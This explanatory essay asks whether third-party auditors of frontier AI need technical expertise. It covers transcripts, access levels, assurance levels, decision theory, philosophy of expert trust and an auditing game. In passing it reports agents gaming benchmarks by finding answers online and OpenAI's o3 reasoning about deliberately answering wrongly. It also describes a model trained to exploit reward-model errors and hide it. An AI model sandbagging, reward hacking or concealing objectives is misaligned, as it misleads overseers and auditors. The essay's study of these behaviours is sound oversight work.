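# Do third-party auditors of frontier AI need technical expertise to use the evidence they are given?

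## What auditors are shown and what they must do with it

In a third-party audit of frontier AI, people outside an AI company examine the company or one of its models and report their findings to somebody else. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model themselves, for example for skill at hacking or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. They publish some of the results in a report called a system card. Readers mostly have to take a system card on trust, because the prompts, the records of the test runs and the discussion of what they meant stay inside the company.

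In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic has also announced that it will take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. How useful such access is depends partly on who receives it, because a biologist, a lawyer, an accountant and a machine-learning engineer will learn different things from the same test logs.

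### Terms

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for an auditing industry. Its more than forty co-authors include staff of several organisations that evaluate models for a living, so they have a stake in the idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, though the word usually means a test of a model. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others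 that its statements are accurate or that it meets some standard.

A third party is a person or organization outside the developer and independent of it. A developer's internal audit department does not count, even if it reports to no one on the product side. The principal is the person or group the auditor acts for, such as the public, a regulator, investors or employees. Some principals send a lay representative, someone without technical training in AI who acts for them.

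Brundage and colleagues want qualified auditors, meaning ones with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. If no single firm has all of this expertise, several firms can combine theirs. How much of it is needed depends on the part of the audit.

### Scores and transcripts

The most familiar evidence is a score, usually the share of tasks that a model passed. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and its score can be misleadingly high or low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of both. Some agents scored too high because they found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs, or copied the official fix for a software bug from the project's history. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) adds a case from τ-Bench, a benchmark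 for customer-service agents. One agent in the benchmark's official code had real test items among the worked examples in its prompt, and the evaluators noticed only after they had finished testing it.

Scores can also come out too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on the airline part of τ-Bench. The usual measure there is the share of tasks that an agent solves on every one of several attempts, in this case five. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing them was bound to raise the average (by arithmetic, agents on average solved less than 2 per cent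 of the faulty tasks on all five attempts). The finding rests instead on the researchers' check of each task by hand.

They could do so because they had transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one run: the instructions and tools the model received, each step it took and what came back, its final answer, and the grader's decision. Readers can also learn things from transcripts that even a corrected score would not reveal. Two of the 13 models scored about the same on the airline tasks, but simulated customers talked one into breaking company policy roughly four times as often as the other.

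An invented example shows the difference at its plainest. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a poorly protected web server. The model gets a command line, a network scanner and the server's address, and it passes if it submits a string of characters hidden on the server. The transcript of one run might read as follows:

1. The model calls the network scanner. The system replies that no such command exists.
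2. The model tries to download the scanner. The test environment blocks outside connections.
3. The model writes a simple scanner of its own and runs it. Every connection times out, including the one to the port on which, according to the instructions, the server is listening.
4. The model reports that it cannot reach the server and submits an empty answer.
5. The grading program compares the empty answer with the hidden string and records a fail.

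An auditor who has only the score will conclude that the model is incapable of the attack, which is a reason to release it. With the transcript, the auditor can see that the model never reached the server. Its ability to break in is therefore still untested, which is a reason to repair the test and run it again.

A non-engineer can notice that something went wrong in step 1, but deciding whether it spoiled the test is harder, since a designer may leave a tool out on purpose to see whether the model can manage without it. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had AI models search transcripts for four kinds of flaw and compared the results with human grades. The search for broken tools did worst. On a scale where 1 means finding every flaw with no false alarms, it scored 0.27 with one AI model and 0.14 with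 another, while the best search for guessable answers scored 0.74. The researchers suspect that the models lacked context, because commands fail all the time in ordinary runs and picking out the failures that matter requires knowing how the designer meant the test to work. On one benchmark, the models flagged missing software packages that the designers had left out deliberately. The models were mid-tier, and the researchers made only a limited effort to get the best out of them, so newer models may do better, but they would still lack the context. The human graders had the benchmark's description and code and settled ambiguous cases as a group, but Mohl and colleagues warn that even they may have overlooked flaws.

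Broken or missing tools are not rare either. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which tool errors were involved in half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which agents often improved by more than 10 per cent when given the missing tool.

### The rest of the folder

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and evaluators call this text the chain of thought. It can reveal a plan that the result does not show. Kirgis and colleagues report that in one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and that it should therefore answer some of them wrongly. In another test, it considered doing the same but then answered honestly, so no score could show that it had considered it. However, a reader cannot assume that the chain of thought gives the true cause of what the model did.

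Test settings are the standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), its tools, its time and computing budget, and the safety filters that were on. They show how hard the testers tried to bring out the most the model can do, an effort evaluators call elicitation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it does not know the answer or because the system prompt forbids it to reply. An auditor who has the settings can tell which is more likely.

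A list of the subjects in the training data, or an estimate of how much hazardous material got past the filters, helps an auditor judge what the model may have learned and therefore what to test. Records of computing use can point to a training run that the company never mentioned.

The remaining evidence concerns people and decisions. In a risk report, or a more formal safety case, a company uses its test results to argue that a risk is acceptable, and the auditor can see which assumptions the argument depends on. Decision logs, such as release checklists, approval emails and records of objections passed up to management, show who approved what and when. Interviews show how closely actual practice follows the written procedure. They also help an auditor decide how much to trust the other documents by revealing who wrote them and under what pressure. The least detailed evidence is an assurance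 from the company with nothing to support it. OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Charnock and colleagues class such yes-or-no statements as the minimal form of disclosure about internal tests.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Besides records, an auditor may get access to the model itself. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, especially if the company also supplies a version without safety training. But nobody can try every input, so what the auditor finds depends on how skilfully they choose which ones to try.

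Grey-box access adds some internal signals, most commonly token probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or word fragment. An auditor can use these to estimate how often a model would give a certain answer without asking it many times. Charnock and colleagues also include the ability to fine-tune a model in this category. Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on the auditor's own data, and it may bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

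White-box access lets auditors inspect and alter a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). They can then look for internal signs of deception, or alter the model's internals to elicit behaviour that questioning did not reveal.

The boundary between black-box and grey-box access is not settled. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues put it under grey-box in their glossary, but their table of audit levels lists it beside black-box access in the lowest row. A principal who hears that the auditor had grey-box access should therefore ask for a list of what that included. Deeper access takes more skill to use, however it is labelled. Anyone can read an answer and most people can follow a chain of thought, but analysing a table of activations takes training and software.

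### Five tasks

What an auditor does with all this comes down to five tasks, which call for different skills.

1. **Confirm that a document or test exists.** A company claims that it ran a cyber evaluation before release. The auditor asks for the results, checks the dates and matches them to the right version of the model. This is ordinary audit method. It becomes technical when the auditor has to make sure that the model in the test is the one that customers use, for which Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures of models, a job for someone with machine-learning skills.

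2. **Check that practice matches a written commitment.** Suppose a company's policy forbids any release until a named committee has approved a risk report. The auditor compares the policy with the approval emails and asks the committee's members what happened. This takes audit method again, and law, because somebody has to decide what the commitment binds the company to and which exceptions it allows. Machine learning enters where the commitment contains a technical term, such as a promise of "adequate" elicitation.

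3. **Recompute a result.** In the lighter version the auditor takes the developer's logs and calculates the score and its margin of error afresh, which takes statistics. In the heavier one the auditor runs the test again. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account by the large developers' industry body, asks for people who know AI architectures, statistics and the field of the risk, together with a near-identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Small changes in wording or in the setting that controls randomness can shift the outcome, and models vary from run to run, so nobody should expect an exact match.

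4. **Judge whether a test measures what it claims to.** A quiz about pathogens may measure the ability to make a weapon, or only a grasp of textbook microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum wants deep knowledge of both evaluation methods and the subject for this kind of review, so a biologist or a security specialist has to take part. Some flaws are plain once someone points them out. Mohl and colleagues describe a task in which a model had to rerun a scientific paper's code and report the labels on the resulting graph. The labels stood in the plotting script, and the model read them off without running anything. The broken server test belongs under this task too.

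5. **Find what is missing.** Here no document in the folder points the way. A company may show its best-behaved model and leave out a riskier one that only its staff use, or test novices and never experts. Part of the work is old audit craft: draw log entries at random, compare public with private documents, give employees a safe way to speak. The rest takes security expertise to trace unexplained computing use, machine learning to think of abilities that nobody probed, and subject knowledge to name the dangers that nobody listed.

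Mohl and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of flaws must read about 75 transcripts without finding one before ruling out a flaw rate of 5 per cent or more. If 5 per cent of transcripts contain a flaw and the reviewer catches four in five, each transcript has a 4 per cent chance of producing a finding. The chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is then 0.96 to the power of 75, or just under 5 per cent. A reviewer who catches only half of the flaws needs about 120 transcripts. A less skilled reviewer therefore has to read more, at least for flaws that the reviewer can recognise at all.

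### How much confidence an audit deserves

An assurance level is the degree of confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given what the auditor could check independently. Financial auditors have long distinguished "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
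|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety cases, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
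| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

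By one very uncertain estimate, an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the upper two.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field up to December 2025 and judged that the best practice reached only AAL-1. Most evaluators had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary customer. They tested a model once, shortly before release, and seldom looked at how the company made decisions. For much of the rest, they relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues name METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models as one of the first audits to reach AAL-1. AAL-2 would have required months of work, grey-box access and auditors who reproduce some of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues thought it achievable by the middle of 2026 if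 companies and auditors first agreed on common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They gave early and late 2027 as possible dates for the upper two levels, but marked both as uncertain.

Auditors' time, at least, was still short well into 2026. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four, according to NPR. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators.

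The levels measure access and effort as much as skill. An auditor at AAL-1 can confirm that documents exist and run tests of the model, but cannot reliably check whether practice matches a written commitment. Of the five tasks, this one needs little machine learning knowledge, but the auditor lacks access to the decision records and most of the staff, and adding engineers to the team would not change that. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor has access to the records, and the audit then depends on people who can analyse a model's internals and verify a data centre's logs.

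## Theoretical arguments about judging evidence one cannot fully understand

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to measure how much an auditor's skill adds to the value of a set of test results. Under this theory, evidence has value only if it could change what someone does. Its value is how much better that person fares, on average, when acting on it than when acting without it.

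### What a blurred reading costs

The statistician David Blackwell, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), used "experiment" for any procedure whose outcome depends partly on an unknown fact and partly on chance, as a test of an AI model does. He called one experiment more informative than another if a person with its results can do at least as well as a person with the other's, whatever the decision and the losses at stake. He proved that an experiment is at least as informative as any blurred copy of itself, which is what remains after someone merges some of the results, or scrambles them at random, without knowing the fact in question.

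A person with the sharp results can always blur them and then do whatever the holder of the blurred copy would do, so the sharp results cannot leave that person worse off. Conversely, if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, the other is a blurred copy of it. In 1951 Blackwell proved this converse only for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a model has a capability. Others extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that limit too.

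A reader who cannot tell a thorough test from a careless one learns less from the result than an expert does. As an invented example, suppose that one new model in five can break into a bank's network. The company tests each model by asking it to try, so a fail is the reassuring result. How reassuring it is depends on elicitation, meaning how well the testers draw out what the model can do. With strong elicitation, 10 per cent of the capable models fail, as do 95 per cent of the incapable ones (the other 5 per cent pass through luck or a grading error). With weak elicitation, 70 per cent of the capable models fail, as do 98 per cent of the incapable ones.

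Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is capable even though it failed. One divides the share of all models that are capable and fail by the share of all models that fail:

- With strong elicitation, 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 of all models are capable and fail, and 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.78 fail in total. The chance is 0.02 / 0.78, or 2.6 per cent.
- With weak elicitation, the same sums give 0.14 / 0.924, or 15.2 per cent.
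- A reader who does not know which test the company ran, and gives each even odds, has to average the failure rates. They come to 40 per cent for capable models and 96.5 per cent for the others, and the chance is 0.08 / 0.852, or 9.4 per cent.

Suppose that a regulator allows a release only if this chance is below 10 per cent. Two models come up for approval, one that failed under strong elicitation and one that failed under weak elicitation. The expert approves only the first. The lay reader puts both at 9.4 per cent and approves both. The lay reader has reasoned correctly from what they know, so more care with the arithmetic would not help.

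A threshold of 10 per cent makes sense if releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a harmless one. Count a harmless model held back as a cost of 1 and a dangerous model released as a cost of 9, and let testers use each kind of elicitation on half of 1,000 models:

| Who decides | Models released | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
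| Someone with no test results, who holds everything back | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| The lay reader | 852 | 80 | 28 | 748 |
| The expert | 390 | 10 | 420 | 510 |

The test results save the lay reader 52 and the expert 290. They are therefore worth less than a fifth as much to the lay reader as to the expert, though the exact ratio depends on the invented numbers.

Expertise does not always change the decision, however. The lay reader's 9.4 per cent is the average of the expert's two figures, 2.6 and 15.2 per cent, weighted by how often each kind of failure occurs. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the general rule that better evidence spreads a reader's conclusions further apart without moving their average. The spread matters only if the threshold falls inside it. At a threshold of 20 per cent, both readers would release both models. At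 5 per cent, both would hold back the weakly tested model, but the lay reader would also hold back the one that had faced strong elicitation. The lay reader's ignorance would then harm the company but would not make the public less safe.

### Where Blackwell's guarantee runs out

Blackwell assumed a reader who draws the right conclusion from each result. An auditor might instead know that there were two kinds of test but mistake each for the other, and so approve models that failed under weak elicitation and hold back the rest. This auditor incurs a loss of 1,038, which is worse than ignoring the results, so a little technical knowledge can do more harm than none if the auditor is confident in it.

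The guarantee also covers only one person deciding alone. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) states it in that form and treats games, in which several people respond to one another, as a separate problem. An audit is closer to a game, because the company decides how hard to test and what to hand over. If the company wants a release and knows that the reader cannot tell strong tests from weak ones, it has every reason to use weak elicitation. A lay reader who realises this should drop the even odds, assume that every failure came from a weak test and approve nothing. A company would then gain nothing by testing honestly. An auditor who can recognise a strong test gives the company a reason to run one, a benefit the table leaves out. But an auditor's skill can also make the evidence worse, because a company that expects a close reading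 may withhold more of its logs or train its models to write a less alarming chain of thought.

Even without such reactions, one cannot always rank two readers. A biologist may notice that a quiz about pathogens covers only textbook knowledge but miss weak elicitation, while a machine-learning engineer may do the reverse. Neither reader's information is a less precise version of the other's, so whose reading is more useful depends on the decision.

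The two tests in the example are easier to compare because the question has only two possible answers. For such questions, Blackwell could describe the comparison in terms of two kinds of error, which here are missing a capable model and raising a false alarm about a harmless one. Weak elicitation raises fewer false alarms, 2 per cent against 5 for the strong test. But an auditor with the strong test could ignore three in five passes at random. That would cut false alarms to 2 per cent and still catch 36 per cent of the capable models, against 30 per cent for the weak test. The strong test is therefore better for every decision.

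The lay reader in the example could do as well as the expert after hearing one word, "strong" or "weak", from someone who knows. Real test results need more explanation than that, but a person who cannot interpret them may likewise be able to find someone who can, provided they can tell whom to believe.

### Choosing an expert instead

Philosophers have argued since Plato about how to judge evidence one cannot fully understand. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considered a lay person who has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim. The lay person may have none of the expert's evidence and may be unable to understand it. Hardwig thought the lay person could still rationally believe the claim, since otherwise most of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational.

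Hardwig concluded that a lay person should normally defer to the expert. The lay person may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is sound. He thought it a mistake to read up on the subject and then make one's own diagnosis. Asking other experts is sensible, but the lay person then has to trust them too. He allowed exceptions for experts who have a stake in the answer, who lie, or who cover for their colleagues. Objections to an expert's character or motives matter more to lay people than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. If the experts disagree and nobody can rank them, the lay person should suspend belief if possible.

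In auditing, the exceptions to the rule of deferring to experts matter more than the rule. The people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it, so an auditor who deferred to them would repeat the company's view. Hardwig's exception for experts with a stake in the matter rules out such deference, but the auditor still has to find an expert elsewhere.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought that lay trust need not be as blind as Hardwig had made it sound. He asked how a novice could reasonably prefer one of two experts who disagree, and found five possible sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified judges rate them (including through credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Each source is less useful in a young field where experts are few and many have worked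 for the same companies.

A novice usually cannot judge an expert's premises from their own knowledge. Goldman calls such premises esoteric statements. But the novice can watch experts debate. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages to, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on speed and polish, because a coached witness has both. AI researchers have since tried a version of this in experiments with lay judges. In an ordinary audit, though, there may be no debate, because the principal receives one report and perhaps a reply from the company. A principal who wants this kind of evidence has to pay for a second opinion.

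Counting the experts on each side is riskier than it looks. Suppose that a reader gives even odds that the elicitation was strong, and asks an evaluator who is right four times out of five. If the evaluator says "strong", the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A second evaluator who is just as reliable, and who reached the same answer independently, takes them to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if the second evaluator merely repeats what the first one said, the figure stays at 80. Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' rule. With H for the claim, X for the first expert and Y for the second, Y's agreement adds weight only if

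P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Even if Y is not a slavish follower, Y's agreement adds no evidence if Y would agree with X as often when X is wrong as when X is right. Two evaluators who use the same weak method on the same model can easily be in this position. They will both miss the capability, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Goldman adds that experts in one field often owe their views to the same few colleagues, even if they have never influenced each other directly, but he expects working scientists to criticise one another enough to be partly independent. A principal can ask whether this is also true of AI evaluators, for instance whether the second evaluator built its own test.

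Credentials have the same weakness, since Goldman treats them as a form of agreement in which established experts certify people who have mastered the experts' own methods. Frontier AI auditing has few credentials so far. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates, and a non-profit body to oversee the auditors. Both would probably have to recruit from the small pool of people they are meant to assess.

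Interests are easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may sponsor the drugs they expect to do well, so the gap does not prove that funding biased the results, but it is a good reason to ask who pays an auditor. Asking this requires no knowledge of machine learning. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between audit work and the industry, in either direction. They also want standard terms that keep companies from choosing auditors they expect to be lenient.

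These rules help with the bias of one expert or one firm. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because the experts who corroborate a claim would then have it too. A research community might exaggerate its findings to outsiders to attract funding. Evaluators could exaggerate risks for this reason, or be too lenient because they depend on the companies for access. A lay principal can discover both motives and still not know which is stronger.

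Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. If an astronomer is often right about such predictions, a novice can recognise the astronomer's expertise without sharing it.

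Claims about dangerous capabilities are harder to check against later events. If an auditor declares a model harmless and somebody later uses it to break into a bank, the auditor was clearly wrong. But if nothing happens, the auditor may have been right, or nobody may have tried hard enough to misuse the model. An auditor's track record also goes out of date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor's past successes concern models that differ from the one being audited. Auditors could build more useful records by writing down, before a release, what they expect outside testers to find afterwards, and having somebody else score these predictions, though principals would have to wait for the results.

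Goldman reached a mixed conclusion, and some philosophers are less hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to him, argues for giving up the search for a solution. For frontier AI at present, a lay principal can readily carry out only one of the five kinds of check, the one on interests. It can rule an expert out, but an honest and independent auditor may still be unable to tell strong elicitation from weak.

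### Fluency without practice

Goldman and Hardwig mostly divide people into experts and novices. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe an intermediate kind of knowledge called interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to practise it. People with contributory expertise can also do the work. Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and learned their language so well that, according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he could essentially pass as one of them, though he could not do their experiments.

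Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, recount an episode that looks much like an audit. In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO. LIGO had a 40-metre prototype detector and was to build 4-kilometre machines at a cost of about $100 million. Collins, who got his arguments from a disaffected LIGO scientist, claimed that the prototype had not taught the team enough about noise to build the large machines with confidence. Barish replied that the prototype was already close to the sensitivity they needed, and that the greater length would supply much of the rest. Collins could follow this answer and see why it might be decisive, but he could not have gone to the laboratory and checked it.

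Collins and Evans think that interactional expertise can be as good as a practitioner's understanding for making technical judgements. The strongest form of their hypothesis is that no purely verbal test could distinguish the two kinds of expert. They concede that this may be wrong and is hard to test. In 2007 they ran imitation games in which a judge asked questions to try to tell blind people from sighted people. They expected the games to show where the hypothesis failed and were surprised when they did not. But blind people have spent their whole lives among the sighted, while an auditor may have spent only a few months among engineers. The games also tested whether people could talk convincingly, which is easier than judging whether a test was any good. Collins and Evans themselves object to people who claim interactional expertise without showing how they acquired it.

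An auditor with this kind of fluency could ask why a tool was missing from a test, understand the engineer's answer and notice if it was evasive, but could not repair the test or run it again. Collins and Evans suspect that fluency decays without regular contact with people who do the work, and in frontier AI many of those people work for the companies under audit. A long cooling-off period would protect an auditor's independence but let their knowledge go out of date. Daily contact keeps an embedded evaluator fluent but may also make them sympathetic to the company. Collins's source at LIGO suggests that spending time with insiders who disagree with the management would be a partial remedy.

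*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) is about how far the right to take part in technical decisions should extend beyond certified experts. Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction, because people without a relevant degree who have become experts through experience are simply experts. Such people form small specialist groups and are not spread through the population. In AI, a hobbyist who has spent two years talking chatbots out of their safety rules might qualify, while an intelligent member of the public with no such experience would not. Collins and Evans also point out that political decisions have to follow a political timetable, so they often come before scientists agree. A release date creates a similar problem for an auditor, who may have to choose between rival experts long before the field has settled what a test measures. Hardwig's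 advice to suspend belief is little use here, because holding back the release is itself a decision and, in the bank example, incurs a loss of 1 for every harmless model.

### Who needs the expertise

One view is that every auditor of frontier AI needs deep technical knowledge. Brundage and colleagues argue for this view partly because many of the details that matter are confidential, and often should be. The public therefore has to rely on whoever can inspect those details, and interpreting them takes expert judgement as well as access. Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should be free to choose their own measures, whereas today they may only get to confirm the ones the company picked. To choose measures, auditors need to be able to tell strong elicitation from weak.

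If auditors had to be experts in everything they judge, nobody could do the job, because no one has mastered all the fields that an audit draws on. Scientists in other fields stopped relying on all-round experts long ago. Hardwig describes a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. None of them could have made the changes in theory that the results might require, because they were experimentalists. Hardwig suggests that in such a case the group may know the result even though no single member does.

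This supports a different view, which Brundage and colleagues also accept, that the team as a whole needs deep expertise but its members can divide it between them. A 1951 theorem by Blackwell gives this view some mathematical support. If a person has several independent pieces of evidence and replaces a blurred one with the sharp original, the evidence as a whole becomes at least as informative as before. So adding a skilled engineer to a team of lawyers should help even if the lawyers learn nothing about engineering, as long as somebody combines the findings properly.

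Combining the specialists' findings is the hard part. A biologist may confirm that a set of questions measures the right knowledge, and an engineer may confirm that the score is correct, while neither asks whether customers will get a search tool that the model lacked in the test. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating evidence about part of a system as if it settled the question about the whole. A team can guard against it by making one lead auditor responsible for the entire report. That person would need something like interactional expertise in each field, enough to question the specialists and notice when their answers do not fit together. Accounting rules already require an auditor who uses a specialist to assess the specialist's competence and objectivity. A lead auditor who cannot make that assessment is in the position of Goldman's novice and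 should tell the principal so.

On a third view, much of the evidence concerns how a company is run, and an ordinary auditor can judge it. Gomez and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into three layers. Audits of the model itself, including its dangerous capabilities and the filters on its answers, need scarce AI safety specialists. For the systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response, IT and security auditors can apply most of what they already know. For governance, such as who may approve a release and how staff can report concerns, auditors can use established methods and need few specialised tools. Gomez and colleagues are writing about internal audit departments, but an outside auditor would need much the same skills. Their ratings of cost and difficulty are judgements, not measurements.

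This view has support beyond the shortage of engineers. Even a perfect test of a model gives no protection if someone can steal its weights. Findings about governance also stay valid longer than test results, because committees and reporting lines change slowly, while a new way around a model's safeguards can invalidate last month's tests. Gomez and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, found that outside assurance seldom covers this part of a company, so general auditors could do useful work there now.

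The bank example shows what a governance auditor without technical expertise could miss. The auditor would ask whether the company tested both models, whether the results reached the right committee, and whether the committee applied the 10 per cent rule. All three answers could be yes even though the company had released a model with a 15.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. The error is in the 9.4 per cent figure that the committee accepted, and the auditor would have to know about elicitation to question it. General auditors can therefore handle many of an audit's questions, including some of the most neglected, but somebody with technical skill has to examine any test result that a release depends on.

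### The pull of the easy check

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits in general drift towards what is easy to check. When auditors cannot easily judge the quality of an organisation's work, they examine the systems by which the organisation controls it. The organisation learns what they look for and produces records to match. The audits go smoothly and reassure the public, but may have little to do with whether the work is any good. In an AI company, the easy things to check would be dates, signatures, committee minutes and whether a written policy exists. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that auditing will turn into a "checkbox exercise".

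Engineers hired as auditors can also drift toward checking what is easiest. They can recompute a benchmark score far more easily than they can find out whether the benchmark measures anything useful, and a recomputed score looks more impressive than a set of minutes. Brundage and colleagues rely more on the rules of the audit. Auditors should be able to change their methods and widen the scope when they find something odd, and should keep companies from gaming the criteria. The body that oversees auditors could withdraw their accreditation, but it would need its own technical staff to recognize a superficial audit. Oversight therefore moves part of the problem up a level, much as asking another expert does in Hardwig's chain.

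There is also a case for the easy checks themselves. If a policy requires a committee's approval and no approval exists, the auditor has a serious finding with little effort. Blackwell's result also implies that extra evidence cannot hurt a single reader who gives it the right weight. The harm Power describes occurs when the public hears that a company followed its procedure and concludes that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they rest on, and a process auditor can do this without technical training. If the auditor wrote "we did not assess how hard the company's testers tried," the regulator in the bank example would know what to ask before approving either model.

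## Experiments that vary what skilled auditors can see

In the bank example, the expert and the lay reader saw the same test results and differed only in skill. Most experiments on auditing AI models instead take people or AI systems that already know how to study a model and vary how much of it they can see.

These experiments test whether black-box access is enough for a proper audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* that it is not. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite researchers who call black-box access a necessary minimum, and others who think the right access depends on the research. These views are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data, so auditors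 have to show what they would gain from it.

### One hidden objective and four teams

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an "auditing game" in which one group trains a model to have a secret flaw and other groups try to find it. The organisers know the flaw, so they can mark each answer right or wrong, which is rarely possible with a real model.

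The flaw in this game concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model gives high scores to some kinds of answer by mistake, the language model may learn to produce them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. One was a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), a later paper on detecting what fine-tuning has changed. Marks and colleagues trained the language model on documents that presented the mistakes as fact, and then trained it to exploit them and to hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models. An auditor who noticed the chocolate in its recipes had found only one effect of this objective, and still had to recognise the objective as the common cause of many odd habits.

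Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth could use the model only through an API, the interface customers use to send text and read answers, and had no access to the training data. The teams used tests of behaviour, searches of the training data and interpretability tools, which are methods for interpreting a model's activations. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data.

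The API team's failure shows that competent researchers with only API access can miss what others find with more access. A black-box audit that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. But the API team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show which of the two the team needed. This matters in negotiations with a company, which might agree to share samples of its training data but refuse access to the weights.

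Four teams are also too few to rule out luck. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, such as a bad first guess, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The game also did not include a less skilled team with full access, which might have failed too.

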